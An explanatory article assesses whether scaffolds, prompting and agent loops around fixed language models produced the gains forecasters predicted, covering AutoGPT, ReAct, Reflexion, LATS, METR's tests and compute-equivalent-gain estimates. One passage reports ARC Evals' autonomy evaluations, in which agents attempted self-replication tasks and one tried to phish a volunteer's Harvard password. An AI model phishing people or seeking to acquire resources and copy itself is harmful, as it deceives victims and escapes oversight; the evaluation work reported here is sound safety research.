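# Did tooling around fixed frontier models deliver the gains forecasters expected?

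## What tooling around a fixed model is, and how its gain can be measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Products such as ChatGPT or the coding assistant Claude Code combine a model with ordinary software, which a developer can rewrite without changing the model. Between 2023 and 2025, many forecasters, researchers and developers expected such software to multiply what existing models could do. It is hard to tell from the products whether it did, because companies tend to change the model and the software at the same time.

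### From model to agent

A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A fixed, or "frozen", model is one whose weights stay the same while the software around it changes. Software turns the user's request into tokens, which are integers standing for words or parts of words. The model generates further tokens one at a time, and software turns those back into text. On its own, the model cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the input must contain any information it needs beyond what it learned in training. Input and output together must fit within a maximum length, called the context window.

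A scaffold is the program that gets round these limits. It calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages what goes into its input. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the scaffold inside Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. If a user wants a bug fixed, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model might then output a request to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs that command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. Over the next calls, the model might request to open one of the files, then edit it, then run the tests. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool request. That can take hundreds of tool calls, and every result lengthens the prompt. Once the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter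 version that stands in for the earlier conversation and serves as a crude memory.

An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes several actions in a row toward a goal. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a model needs at least memory and tools to count as an agent. "Harness" is an increasingly common word for scaffold. Some writers use "scaffold" for the prompt and tool definitions and "harness" for the program that runs them, but the two are hard to separate in practice.

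Tooling means everything that people add around a fixed model. Besides scaffolds, it includes better-worded prompts, retrieval (finding documents relevant to a request and putting them in the input) and repeated attempts at the same task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its tries. Over three tries, the chance that all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. But the 98% is only useful if a verifier (a test, a program or another model that judges whether an answer is right) can pick out a successful attempt.

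People who test models for dangerous abilities use tooling for elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. An evaluator who asks a plain question and gets a poor answer may have learned little about what a determined user could get out of the model. The techniques in the British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* are mostly tooling, such as access to a command line, a choice among several candidate answers, or an agent scaffold. The institute also cites research that equates the benefit of elicitation with that of using five to twenty times more training compute, a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If gains of that size remain unused, existing models have a large capability overhang, which is the gap between what they are seen to do and what they could do with better tooling.

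### Four reasons an AI product improves

When a coding assistant solves more problems this year than last, at least one of four things has happened. The developer may have trained a new base model from scratch on a very large body of text. It may have given an existing base model more post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where training rewards good outputs. It may have improved the tooling. Or it may be using more computing on each task, through longer reasoning or more attempts. Only the last two leave the model's weights fixed.

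Headline accounts of progress often mix gains from changing a model with gains from using a fixed model better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international panel of experts, attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, and less to model size alone. Only post-training changes the model's weights, so this finding alone doesn't show how much improvement came from a fixed model. The two sources are also hard to separate, because "reasoning" models improve when they generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, but largely because developers trained them to do so.

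Something similar has happened to scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes planning, tool use and error recovery moving from the surrounding software into the model's parameters. A model in 2026 may therefore do unprompted what a programmer wrote into a scaffold in 2023. The cleanest rule is to credit a gain to training whenever the weights changed, even if the idea began as tooling. This can give too little credit to the people who had the idea, but the forecasts at issue were about what software could do for existing models.

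Outsiders cannot always see which of the four changed. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, faced this problem when measuring how much post-training and tooling had each improved GPT-4. It excluded GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model, so a higher score could have come from that model rather than from post-training or tooling.

### The two-by-two comparison

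Researchers usually measure progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is normally the percentage of tasks solved, so the difference between two scores is given in percentage points. A rise from 20% to 30% is 10 points, but it also means 50% more tasks solved.

Running the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds, on the same tasks, isolates the effect of tooling. The numbers in this table are invented.

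| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| New model | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Gain from new model | 30 points | 25 points | |

A company that upgraded both would announce a rise from 20% to 55%, or 35 points. The scaffold's share of that rise depends on which upgrade is counted first. If the scaffold is first, it contributed 10 points, or 29% of the rise. If the model is first, the scaffold contributed 5 points, or 14%. Since neither order is the correct one, no single share of the progress belongs to tooling. Averaging the two results gives 7.5 points, but that is only an accounting convention. The table does show that the new scaffold adds less to the new model than to the old one, perhaps because the new model already checks its work without a prompt to do so.

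The size of the gain also depends on the scale used. The scaffold multiplies the old model's score by 1.5 and the new model's by only 1.1, but it removes nearly equal shares of their failures, an eighth of the old model's and a tenth of the new one's. A claim that tooling "multiplies" ability is easiest to meet when the starting score is low.

Published results seldom fill in all four cells. *Corral*, the framework behind *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), varies model and scaffold independently because researchers routinely report gains over a base model but rarely work out how much of the gain comes from the scaffold.

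*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a complete set of scores, though its subject was noise. It tested Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and DeepSWE-preview, the same model with further training for coding, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Each model ran in a minimal scaffold and in a richer one, R2E-Gym. With the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) at zero, the richer scaffold raised Qwen3-32B's score from 16.4% to 22.3% but lowered DeepSWE-preview's from 20.4% to 19.2%, even though DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym.

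A comparison that holds every setting equal can still be unfair to one of the models. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% in the minimal scaffold and 34.4% in the richer one, far above its scores at temperature zero.

Better models do not always gain less from tooling, though the invented table might suggest that they do. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting any data that better models would gain less, then tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions. Among Anthropic's three models, after he excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions shrank as predicted, from 25 points for the weakest model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest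 for the strongest model.

I would not rely too heavily on the 28, because Starace's simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the figure combines the effects of the loop and the tools.

 The best-minus-worst gap among three scaffolds is also never negative, so chance alone produces a small one.

Other things can also change the score. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, separates six factors that an experimenter should hold fixed or vary one at a time, including the service used to access the model. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one.

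### Chance and the choice of baseline

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, conventionally less than 5% of the time. Even a large difference can fail this test, as an experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows. On 15 customer-service tasks, changing only the scaffold reduced the number OpenAI's GPT-4o solved from 10 to 6, a drop of 27 points. Eight tasks changed outcome, six for the worse and two for the better. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 29% of the time. The scaffold may well have had an effect, but 15 tasks are too few to establish it.

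Adding tasks reduces the chance error in a benchmark score, but slowly, because the standard error for a single pass over n questions with success rate p is √(p(1−p)/n). With 198 questions and a success rate of 77%, the standard error is 3 points, so chance can move the score by nearly 6 points either way. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found scores between 74% and 80% on a 198-question science test when it varied the prompt and temperature, and it rightly treated the spread as not significant.

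Agents also add noise, because one different word early in a run can lead to a different command and then a different solution. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, and scores for the same set-up differed by as much as 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, with typical noise, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 10-point gain can show up in a single run, so noise is less of a concern for the large gains the forecasters predicted.

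The size of a measured gain can depend more on the baseline than on the scaffold being tested. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, the raw base model in a simple scaffold solved 5% of a mixed set of tasks. After OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version solved 30% in the same scaffold. With all of METR's extra tools, and a trained model choosing among eight candidate actions at each step, it solved 38%. That final score is 33 points above the raw model's, a more than sevenfold improvement, but the gain on fixed weights is 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR also tried two publicly available scaffolds that did noticeably worse than its simple one. Measured against either of those, the same final system would have shown a larger gain.

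A fair baseline is therefore simple but competent. METR's (2024) guidelines give a reasonable minimum: the model should be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and have some way to handle tasks too long for its context window. The baseline and the tooling being tested also need the same amount of compute. Otherwise, gains that extra attempts alone would have produced may be attributed to the tooling's design. METR allowed every agent 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance had levelled off.

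### What would count as the forecasters being right

The forecasts hold up if tooling, with the model's weights fixed, produced a large gain over a competent simple baseline and that gain carried over to useful work. A natural measure of "large" is the gain from a new model. In METR's experiment, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the same full scaffold raised the score by roughly as much as post-training did, about 25 points. The forecasters would be right if tooling regularly produced gains of that size, but not if it added only 2 or 3 points, however many runs confirmed the smaller gain.

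A gain can also be real on one model and disappear on the next. The forecasters would then be right about the older model, but nobody could predict future performance by adding the old gain to the new model's score.

The requirement of useful work is the hardest to check. Developers can tune a scaffold so closely to a benchmark that it helps with little else, which is why METR kept its test tasks out of the development of its agents. Even a score obtained without such tuning may not carry over to real work. The international safety report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in the real world. Evidence that a change in tooling, with the model held fixed, helped people finish more work, or finish it faster or better, would count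 for more than any leaderboard result.

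## 2023: AutoGPT, the first agents and the claims made for them

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On 30 March the game designer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that called GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal without a person typing each request. BabyAGI, a similar program by the investor Yohei Nakajima, followed three days later. Neither program changed GPT-4's weights. AutoGPT soon became the most popular project on GitHub, the website where programmers share code.

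### GPT-4 in a loop

A user gave AutoGPT a goal, such as planning a child's birthday party. AutoGPT put the goal into a prompt with a list of actions GPT-4 could request, and GPT-4 divided the goal into smaller tasks. AutoGPT then carried out the action GPT-4 chose, such as a web search, and called GPT-4 again to judge whether the task was complete, then tried again or moved on depending on the answer. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's reading of the code, also describes an extra call in which GPT-4 criticised its own action. Because the context window was limited, AutoGPT saved notes to files, searched them for passages similar to the current situation and added those to the prompt.

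Richards's project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, promised a program that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering in a post of 2 April, which the newsletter TheTechOasis reproduced. He compared one call to GPT to one instruction on a computer.

The neuroscientist Seth Herd made perhaps the strongest prediction. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023), he thought it very likely that these loops would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM". On 18 April, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he wrote that the question was "not whether, but how much, and how easily". He compared GPT-4 to fast, automatic human thinking and argued that software could add two things it lacked, memory of past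 events and the executive function that keeps people on task. He expected each addition to make the others more useful, but allowed that larger models might overtake this approach.

Neither Herd nor Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave a figure for the improvement. In *On AutoGPT* (April 2023), Mowshowitz expected "a number of large step-jumps in capability" as people improved the parts, even if the models stayed the same. He wrote that AutoGPT had so far achieved "absolutely nothing", though he softened this slightly because some users had found it handy for market research.

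### How the loops failed

AutoGPT often repeated an action that had already failed, or strayed from its task. Sequoia Capital attributed the repetition partly to a lack of outside feedback, which meant that GPT-4 could invent a step and nothing in the loop would show that it was imaginary. Mowshowitz thought the repetition was easy enough to fix. Herd suggested asking the model whether its recent actions seemed repetitive.

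Lost context was another problem. When the prompt is full, a scaffold that drops old material may drop a fact needed for the next step. Splitting the work among several copies of the model doesn't avoid this, because each copy has only the information that another has passed on.

Even without these faults, long tasks are hard because errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and its chance of completing 100 steps is about 0.6%. If it got each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps would be about 82%.

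Real agents can sometimes detect and repair a mistake. If the 95% agent repaired half its errors, its effective reliability would be 97.5% per step, and its chance of completing 20 steps would rise to 60%. A modest improvement in catching errors could therefore make the same model much more reliable on long tasks. But the agent needs a way to detect its errors.

### ReAct, Reflexion and tree search

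AutoGPT's loop was a variation on ReAct, a method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had tried on Google's PaLM model with its weights frozen. The prompt contains a few worked examples written by people. The model writes a "thought" about what to do next, then an action, such as a search for a Wikipedia article. Software runs the search and adds the article's first five sentences to the prompt as an "observation". The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer.

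ReAct did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. It answered 27.4% correctly, against 28.7% for a plain prompt and 29.4% for chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step without searching. Searching reduced invented facts, which caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures in a hand-checked sample and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Falling back on a vote among several chains of thought when ReAct found no answer raised accuracy to 35.1%.

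ReAct did better on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where it beat systems trained for the task by 34 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on such tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. If that is right, ReAct should do much worse on problems unlike its examples.

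Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced, lets an agent retry a whole task:

1. The model attempts the task, often using ReAct.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a program, a set of tests or another call to a model.
3. After a failure, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
4. The scaffold saves the explanation, usually keeping between one and three of them, and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt.

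In ALFWorld, the evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds, Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage points more than ReAct alone. On HotpotQA it raised GPT-4's score from 39% to 51%, but the agent was told after each attempt whether its answer matched the correct one, and people who use an agent to find an answer usually don't have the correct one to check against.

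In the coding experiments, reflection helped only when the agent could also test its code. Reflexion is best known for scoring 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but Shinn and colleagues also tested it on 50 harder problems, removing one part at a time. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, apparently because it could not tell when its code was already right and made harmful edits. Tests without reflection left the score at 60%, and both together raised it to 68%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving.

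Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced the single line of attempts with a tree. Each point in the tree records the actions and observations so far. Their method, LATS, repeats six operations:

1. In selection, the program moves down the tree from the start, at each fork taking the branch with the highest value of V(s) + w√(ln N(p)/N(s)). V(s) is the branch's estimated value, N(s) is the number of visits to it and N(p) is the number of visits to the point above it. The second term favours branches that the program has rarely tried, and w sets how strongly.
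2. In expansion, the model proposes several next actions, typically five, and the program tries each and records the result.
3. In evaluation, the model scores each new branch after seeing that result. The program combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. In simulation, the program follows the most promising branches until the attempt ends.
5. In backpropagation, it uses the outcome to update the average value of every point along the path.
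6. In reflection, after a failure, the model writes an explanation for use in later attempts, as in Reflexion.

With GPT-3.5, LATS answered 63% of 100 HotpotQA questions, against 32% for a single ReAct attempt. Extra attempts account for only part of this gain, since the best of 250 ReAct attempts, a similar amount of sampling, reached 42%. That leaves a large gain of 21 points for the search itself. But LATS also received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and a successful search used about 173,000 tokens on average. The method also needs to return to earlier states, which is easy with a Wikipedia search but not after an agent has sent an email.

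These methods could get much more out of a fixed model when an external signal showed whether an attempt had succeeded. AutoGPT's users wanted help with market research and party planning, which had no such signal.

### Christiano's argument about untaken gains

In July 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, reasoned that month that if they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal to what AI could do, a small extra investment in agents could produce a large jump in capability. Such available gains from better tooling are one form of capability overhang.

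Christiano worried that agents would improve suddenly later, when their growing value drew more investment and companies quickly made the easy improvements. He thought that improving agents in 2023 would make some of those improvements early and leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He expected the later slowdown to be larger for work in neglected areas than in well-funded ones, because investment in neglected areas could grow more easily later.

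On that guess, society still loses half a day overall. But Christiano valued later time more, because researchers would be able to study dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying more attention. He guessed that for technical safety work, a day when AI was very powerful was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. The half day gained later would then roughly make up for the full day lost in 2023, which is why he was ambivalent about faster progress on agents.

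He also preferred agents because they are built from steps that people can read and check, which he thought was safer than training one large system end to end. Better agents would also let people reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. If existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, he thought the case for agents would be even stronger, and the priority would be to notice the overhang and slow the move past GPT-4.

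Christiano's argument depends on how much better agents could get, and he offered no measurement of that. If the possible gain was small, low spending on agents left little overhang. He did not take AutoGPT's popularity as evidence of a large gain. He remarked that AutoGPT and LangChain, a toolkit for building such programs, had become popular before they worked in practice. He expected general inventions like these to matter less than laborious work on products for particular fields.

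### What the tests found

ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's organisation that later became METR, tested whether agents were close to surviving on their own by earning money, acquiring computers and copying themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for four agents, built from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and given 12 tasks each. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system, and at least one agent completed each of three other tasks: making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and finding an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the remaining eight, which ranged from creating a Bitcoin wallet to fine-tuning a language model.

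In one run, an agent asked to phish a volunteer for their Harvard password accumulated errors over more than a hundred actions, with almost no human help. It researched a different person with the same name, wrote a plausible email based on that research and built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. It then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site.

The test also included a small comparison of scaffolds on a fixed model. The published results identify the agents only by number, but the descriptions of their failures make it fairly clear which is which. GPT-4 appears to have completed two tasks with only a command line and room to reason, and four with a web browser and the ability to delegate. Both extra tasks involved reading web pages, and ARC Evals had used one of them while developing the browser. An earlier version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not finished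 fine-tuning, seems to have completed one task with nearly the same browser and delegation scaffold. With one run per task, these differences are too small to show whether tooling or training helped more.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested everyday assistance rather than autonomy. Its 466 questions have short, checkable answers, such as the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial. Level 1 questions take people up to about five steps, and level 3 questions can take any number. The last column below weights each level by its number of questions.

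| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.7% |

AutoGPT raised GPT-4's overall score by half a point, a smaller gain than OpenAI's next model made without tools. It also took an average of 7.6 minutes on a level 1 question, compared with about 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone. Mialon and colleagues suspected that its prompts and settings were partly to blame.

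Plugins, which let GPT-4 browse the web, read files or run code, did far better. They raised its level 1 score by 21 points, close to the 25-point gain that METR later measured, on different tasks, from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. But a researcher chose the plugins for each question, so a person was doing part of the agent's job. GPT-4 therefore benefited from tools in 2023, but software meant to choose them in a person's place was not useful.

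### The sceptics' case

Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that many developers had concluded AutoGPT was unfit for real products. Some of their complaints, such as the cost of so many calls to GPT-4, could fade with cheaper models. A deeper objection was that the missing ability had to come from the model. If GPT-4 could work through a long task, even a crude loop should have revealed some of that ability. A better loop might stop an agent from repeating a failed command, but the model still has to work out why the command failed. ARC Evals' agents were often bad at this, attributing errors to their login details when the fault was in their code.

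Kinniment and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same failures. They thought rapid improvement was plausible because repetition and invented facts can depend on how a scaffold presents a problem, and few people had yet done serious research on scaffolds. They also warned that their results did not set an upper limit on what the models could do. The sceptics were right about AutoGPT, but its failures did not show how much a better scaffold would achieve.

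Herd later conceded, in a comment on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected. He said step-by-step reasoning had worked less well than he hoped until developers trained models such as OpenAI's o1 specifically for it, and agents had struggled to read web pages until they used models that could process images. He also thought companies had been keener to improve models than agents. He still expected agents to become very capable, but the fixes he named for reasoning and reading web pages both came from new or further-trained models.

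## 2023 and 2024: forecasts that expressed tooling gains as training compute

Herd and Mowshowitz expected large gains from the software around GPT-4 but put no number on them. A single number was hard to get from benchmark scores, because 10 points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller advance than 10 points on a quiz. At the end of 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Three months later, three other researchers used that unit to estimate that the gains were growing by roughly a factor of ten a year.

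### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute is a natural yardstick because scores tend to rise with it fairly regularly, and because developers were paying so much for it. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. They defined the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
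2. Measure its score with the enhancement, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a web browser does as well as a plain model trained with five times as much compute, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5. The definition assumes that developers balance model size against the amount of training text to reach a given score with the least compute.

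Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. Those papers rarely include enough models to show exactly how much training compute would match the gain from an enhancement, so most of their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) figures are lower bounds. If a small model with an enhancement beats a plain model trained with 26 times as much compute, the CEG is above 26. In a few cases, they assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. If a tenfold increase adds g points and the enhancement adds d points, the CEG is 10^(d/g).

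### Which of the gains came from tooling

The survey covers five types of enhancement. Tool enhancements teach a model to use new tools, such as the calculator and search engine that Toolformer uses. Prompting enhancements change the input, such as by adding a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Scaffolding enhancements include agents such as AutoGPT and LATS. Solution-choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one. Data enhancements supply better examples for fine-tuning, such as the cleaned science papers used for Google's Minerva or the human ratings used for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

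| Enhancement | CEG | One-time training cost (share of original) | Cost per answer (multiple of original) | Answering model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 | fixed |
| Chain of thought | above 9 on several tests | none | 10 | fixed |
| LATS | above 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 | fixed |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | above 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 | fixed, with a second model trained as verifier |
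| AlphaCode's methods | about 6 on coding problems | 0.45% | under 2 | changed |
| Toolformer | from no gain to above 20 | 0.1% | 1 | changed |
| Minerva's cleaned data | from about 5 to above 67 | 10% | 1 | changed |
| InstructGPT | from no gain to above 3,900 | 0.3% | 1 | changed |

Most of the enhancements in the full survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20, but most were not tooling. Of the fourteen rows in the survey's summary that have a CEG, only three involved no further training: few-shot prompting, chain of thought and agents. Two more kept the answering model fixed but trained a second model to check its answers. The other nine, including WebGPT and RETRO, two systems for looking things up, involved further training of the answering model.

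Although Davidson and colleagues classify AlphaCode, DeepMind's coding system, under solution choice, five of the six methods behind its figure changed how DeepMind fine-tuned the model. Together, those five raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.4%. Only the sixth method chose among answers, by grouping programs that behaved alike and submitting one from each group. With 1,000 candidate programs, the score after adding it was 12.2%.

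Giving AlphaCode more attempts provides a cleaner result for tooling. A version with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) and a million candidate programs per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train, so the extra attempts had a CEG above 100, but they used 1,000 times as much compute per problem.

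### The estimate for LATS on HotpotQA

The largest compute-equivalent gain in the survey for a scaffold on a fixed model is about 400, for LATS on HotpotQA, and it shows how heavily such estimates can depend on their inputs.

With GPT-3.5, the best version of LATS, which tries chain of thought first and searches Wikipedia only if that fails, scored 71%, or 39 points more than ReAct. To convert points into compute, Davidson and colleagues used scores from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HotpotQA with a plain prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and GPT-4 scored 37.2%, a gap of about 15 points. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's training compute, but common estimates put GPT-4's at ten times GPT-3.5's. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the 39-point gain from LATS equals 39/15, or 2.6, tenfold increases, which gives a CEG of 10^2.6, or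 about 400.

Small changes in the gap change the CEG a lot because the gap is in the exponent. If GPT-4 had been 20 points ahead, the CEG would be 10^(39/20), or about 90. Chance could just about produce a gap that large, because Chen and colleagues used 500 questions, which gives the gap a 95% range of roughly 9 to 20 points if the two scores are independent.

The gap also varies with the prompt. It was 17 points with chain of thought, which gives a CEG of about 200, and 10.6 points with ReAct, which gives about 4,800. The ReAct gap is arguably the right one to use, since the 39-point gain starts from a ReAct score. Davidson and colleagues called their estimate very uncertain, which is fair, because they fitted a line to only two models.

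The 39-point gain is also open to question because LATS had many more attempts than ReAct. Compared with the best of 250 ReAct attempts, the ReAct version of LATS gained only 21 points. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that would be a CEG of about 25, a sixteenth of the headline figure but still more than the estimated increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### Why the estimates tend to be too high

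Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of the problems with their survey. Researchers tend to test a new method on benchmarks where it does well, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) without that comparison, so their survey omits the less flattering cases.

A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute does little to improve the benchmark score. InstructGPT's CEG of 3,900 is based on how often people preferred its answers, which OpenAI had trained it to improve. Making the plain model 130 times larger improved those ratings less than a better prompt did. On many other language tests, InstructGPT showed no gain.

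Undertrained comparison models inflate the figures further. The chain-of-thought estimate uses Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. With proper training it would have scored higher, and a smaller version using chain of thought would have matched it less easily. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate with newer Anthropic models, which were probably better trained, and the CEG on seven benchmarks was between 1.2 and 2, far below the 9 or more in the main table. Those benchmarks also involved less maths and symbol manipulation, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so undertraining may not explain the whole drop. Still, chain of thought is one of only three entries that involve no training, and on these tests it helped no more than doubling training compute would have.

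On an eighth benchmark, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. Yet the calculated CEG was 0.05, which would make chain of thought equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. The calculation failed because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way.

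Many agents have no compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because no amount of extra training compute would let the bare model match them. Training does not give a model a web connection or somewhere to run code. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead, but had little data for this.

Later work shows that even where a bare model can attempt the task, scale replaces some scaffolds more easily than others. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained "student" models to work without the scaffold their "teachers" used. Students the same size as their teachers performed worse than them, but larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, assuming a conjecture in complexity theory, that a scaffold carrying out a search can compute things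 that a class of models limited to short reasoning cannot.

Davidson and colleagues thought their estimates were still informative in aggregate, and concluded that enhancements could cheaply provide what would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pre-training. Pooling many rough estimates reduces random error but not errors that mostly point the same way, and selective benchmarks, weak baselines and undertrained models all push the CEG up.

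### From single gains to a yearly trend

If a model leaks, or its developer releases it openly, people can keep enhancing it for years. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) estimated how much more capable such a model would become. They published the estimate in March 2024 as part of work for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. They counted any enhancement that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and made each answer at most 100 times as expensive, which included fine-tuning.

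Each published CEG applied only to particular benchmarks, so they first reduced it to estimate the gain on a hypothetical "average task". They considered five important kinds of task: question answering, common-sense reasoning, maths, coding and mixed collections. As a rule of thumb, they multiplied each enhancement's CEG by the fraction of these kinds it helped with. WebGPT had a CEG of about 20 on question answering and seemed somewhat useful elsewhere, so they multiplied 20 by 2/5 to get 8. This estimate is generous, because CEGs are multipliers and a geometric mean suits them better. The geometric mean of a CEG of 20 on two kinds of task and a CEG of 1, meaning no gain, on the other three is 20^(2/5), or about 3.3.

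Most of the other single figures were chosen more loosely. LATS had estimated compute-equivalent gains of about 20 on HumanEval and 400 on HotpotQA, and its overall figure was set at 20. The figure for chain of thought was set at 3, between the original result and the much lower one from newer models.

Next, Lifland and colleagues had to decide how much enhancements of the same type add to one another. When a new one appeared, they took the smaller of its CEG and the running total, raised it to a power they called the new enhancement's composability, and multiplied the result by the larger number. A power of 1 means the gains multiply in full, and a power of 0 means the smaller one adds nothing. Few-shot prompting had a CEG of 26, and chain of thought had a CEG of 3 with a composability of 0.5, so the total for prompting was 3^0.5 × 26, or 45. Earlier scaffolds had a total of 7, and LATS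 had a CEG of 20 with a composability of 0.4, so the total for scaffolds was 7^0.4 × 20, or 44.

To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from highest to lowest, C₀ to C₄, and calculated

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

with M = 0.6. The largest total counts in full, the next to the power 0.6, the next to the power 0.36, and so on. They described M as arbitrary and chose it partly by trying combinations and seeing what looked about right. They had one data point in favour of a higher value. On HotpotQA, ReAct had a CEG of about 4 and LATS about 400, and the two together came to about 1,850, slightly more than full multiplication would give.

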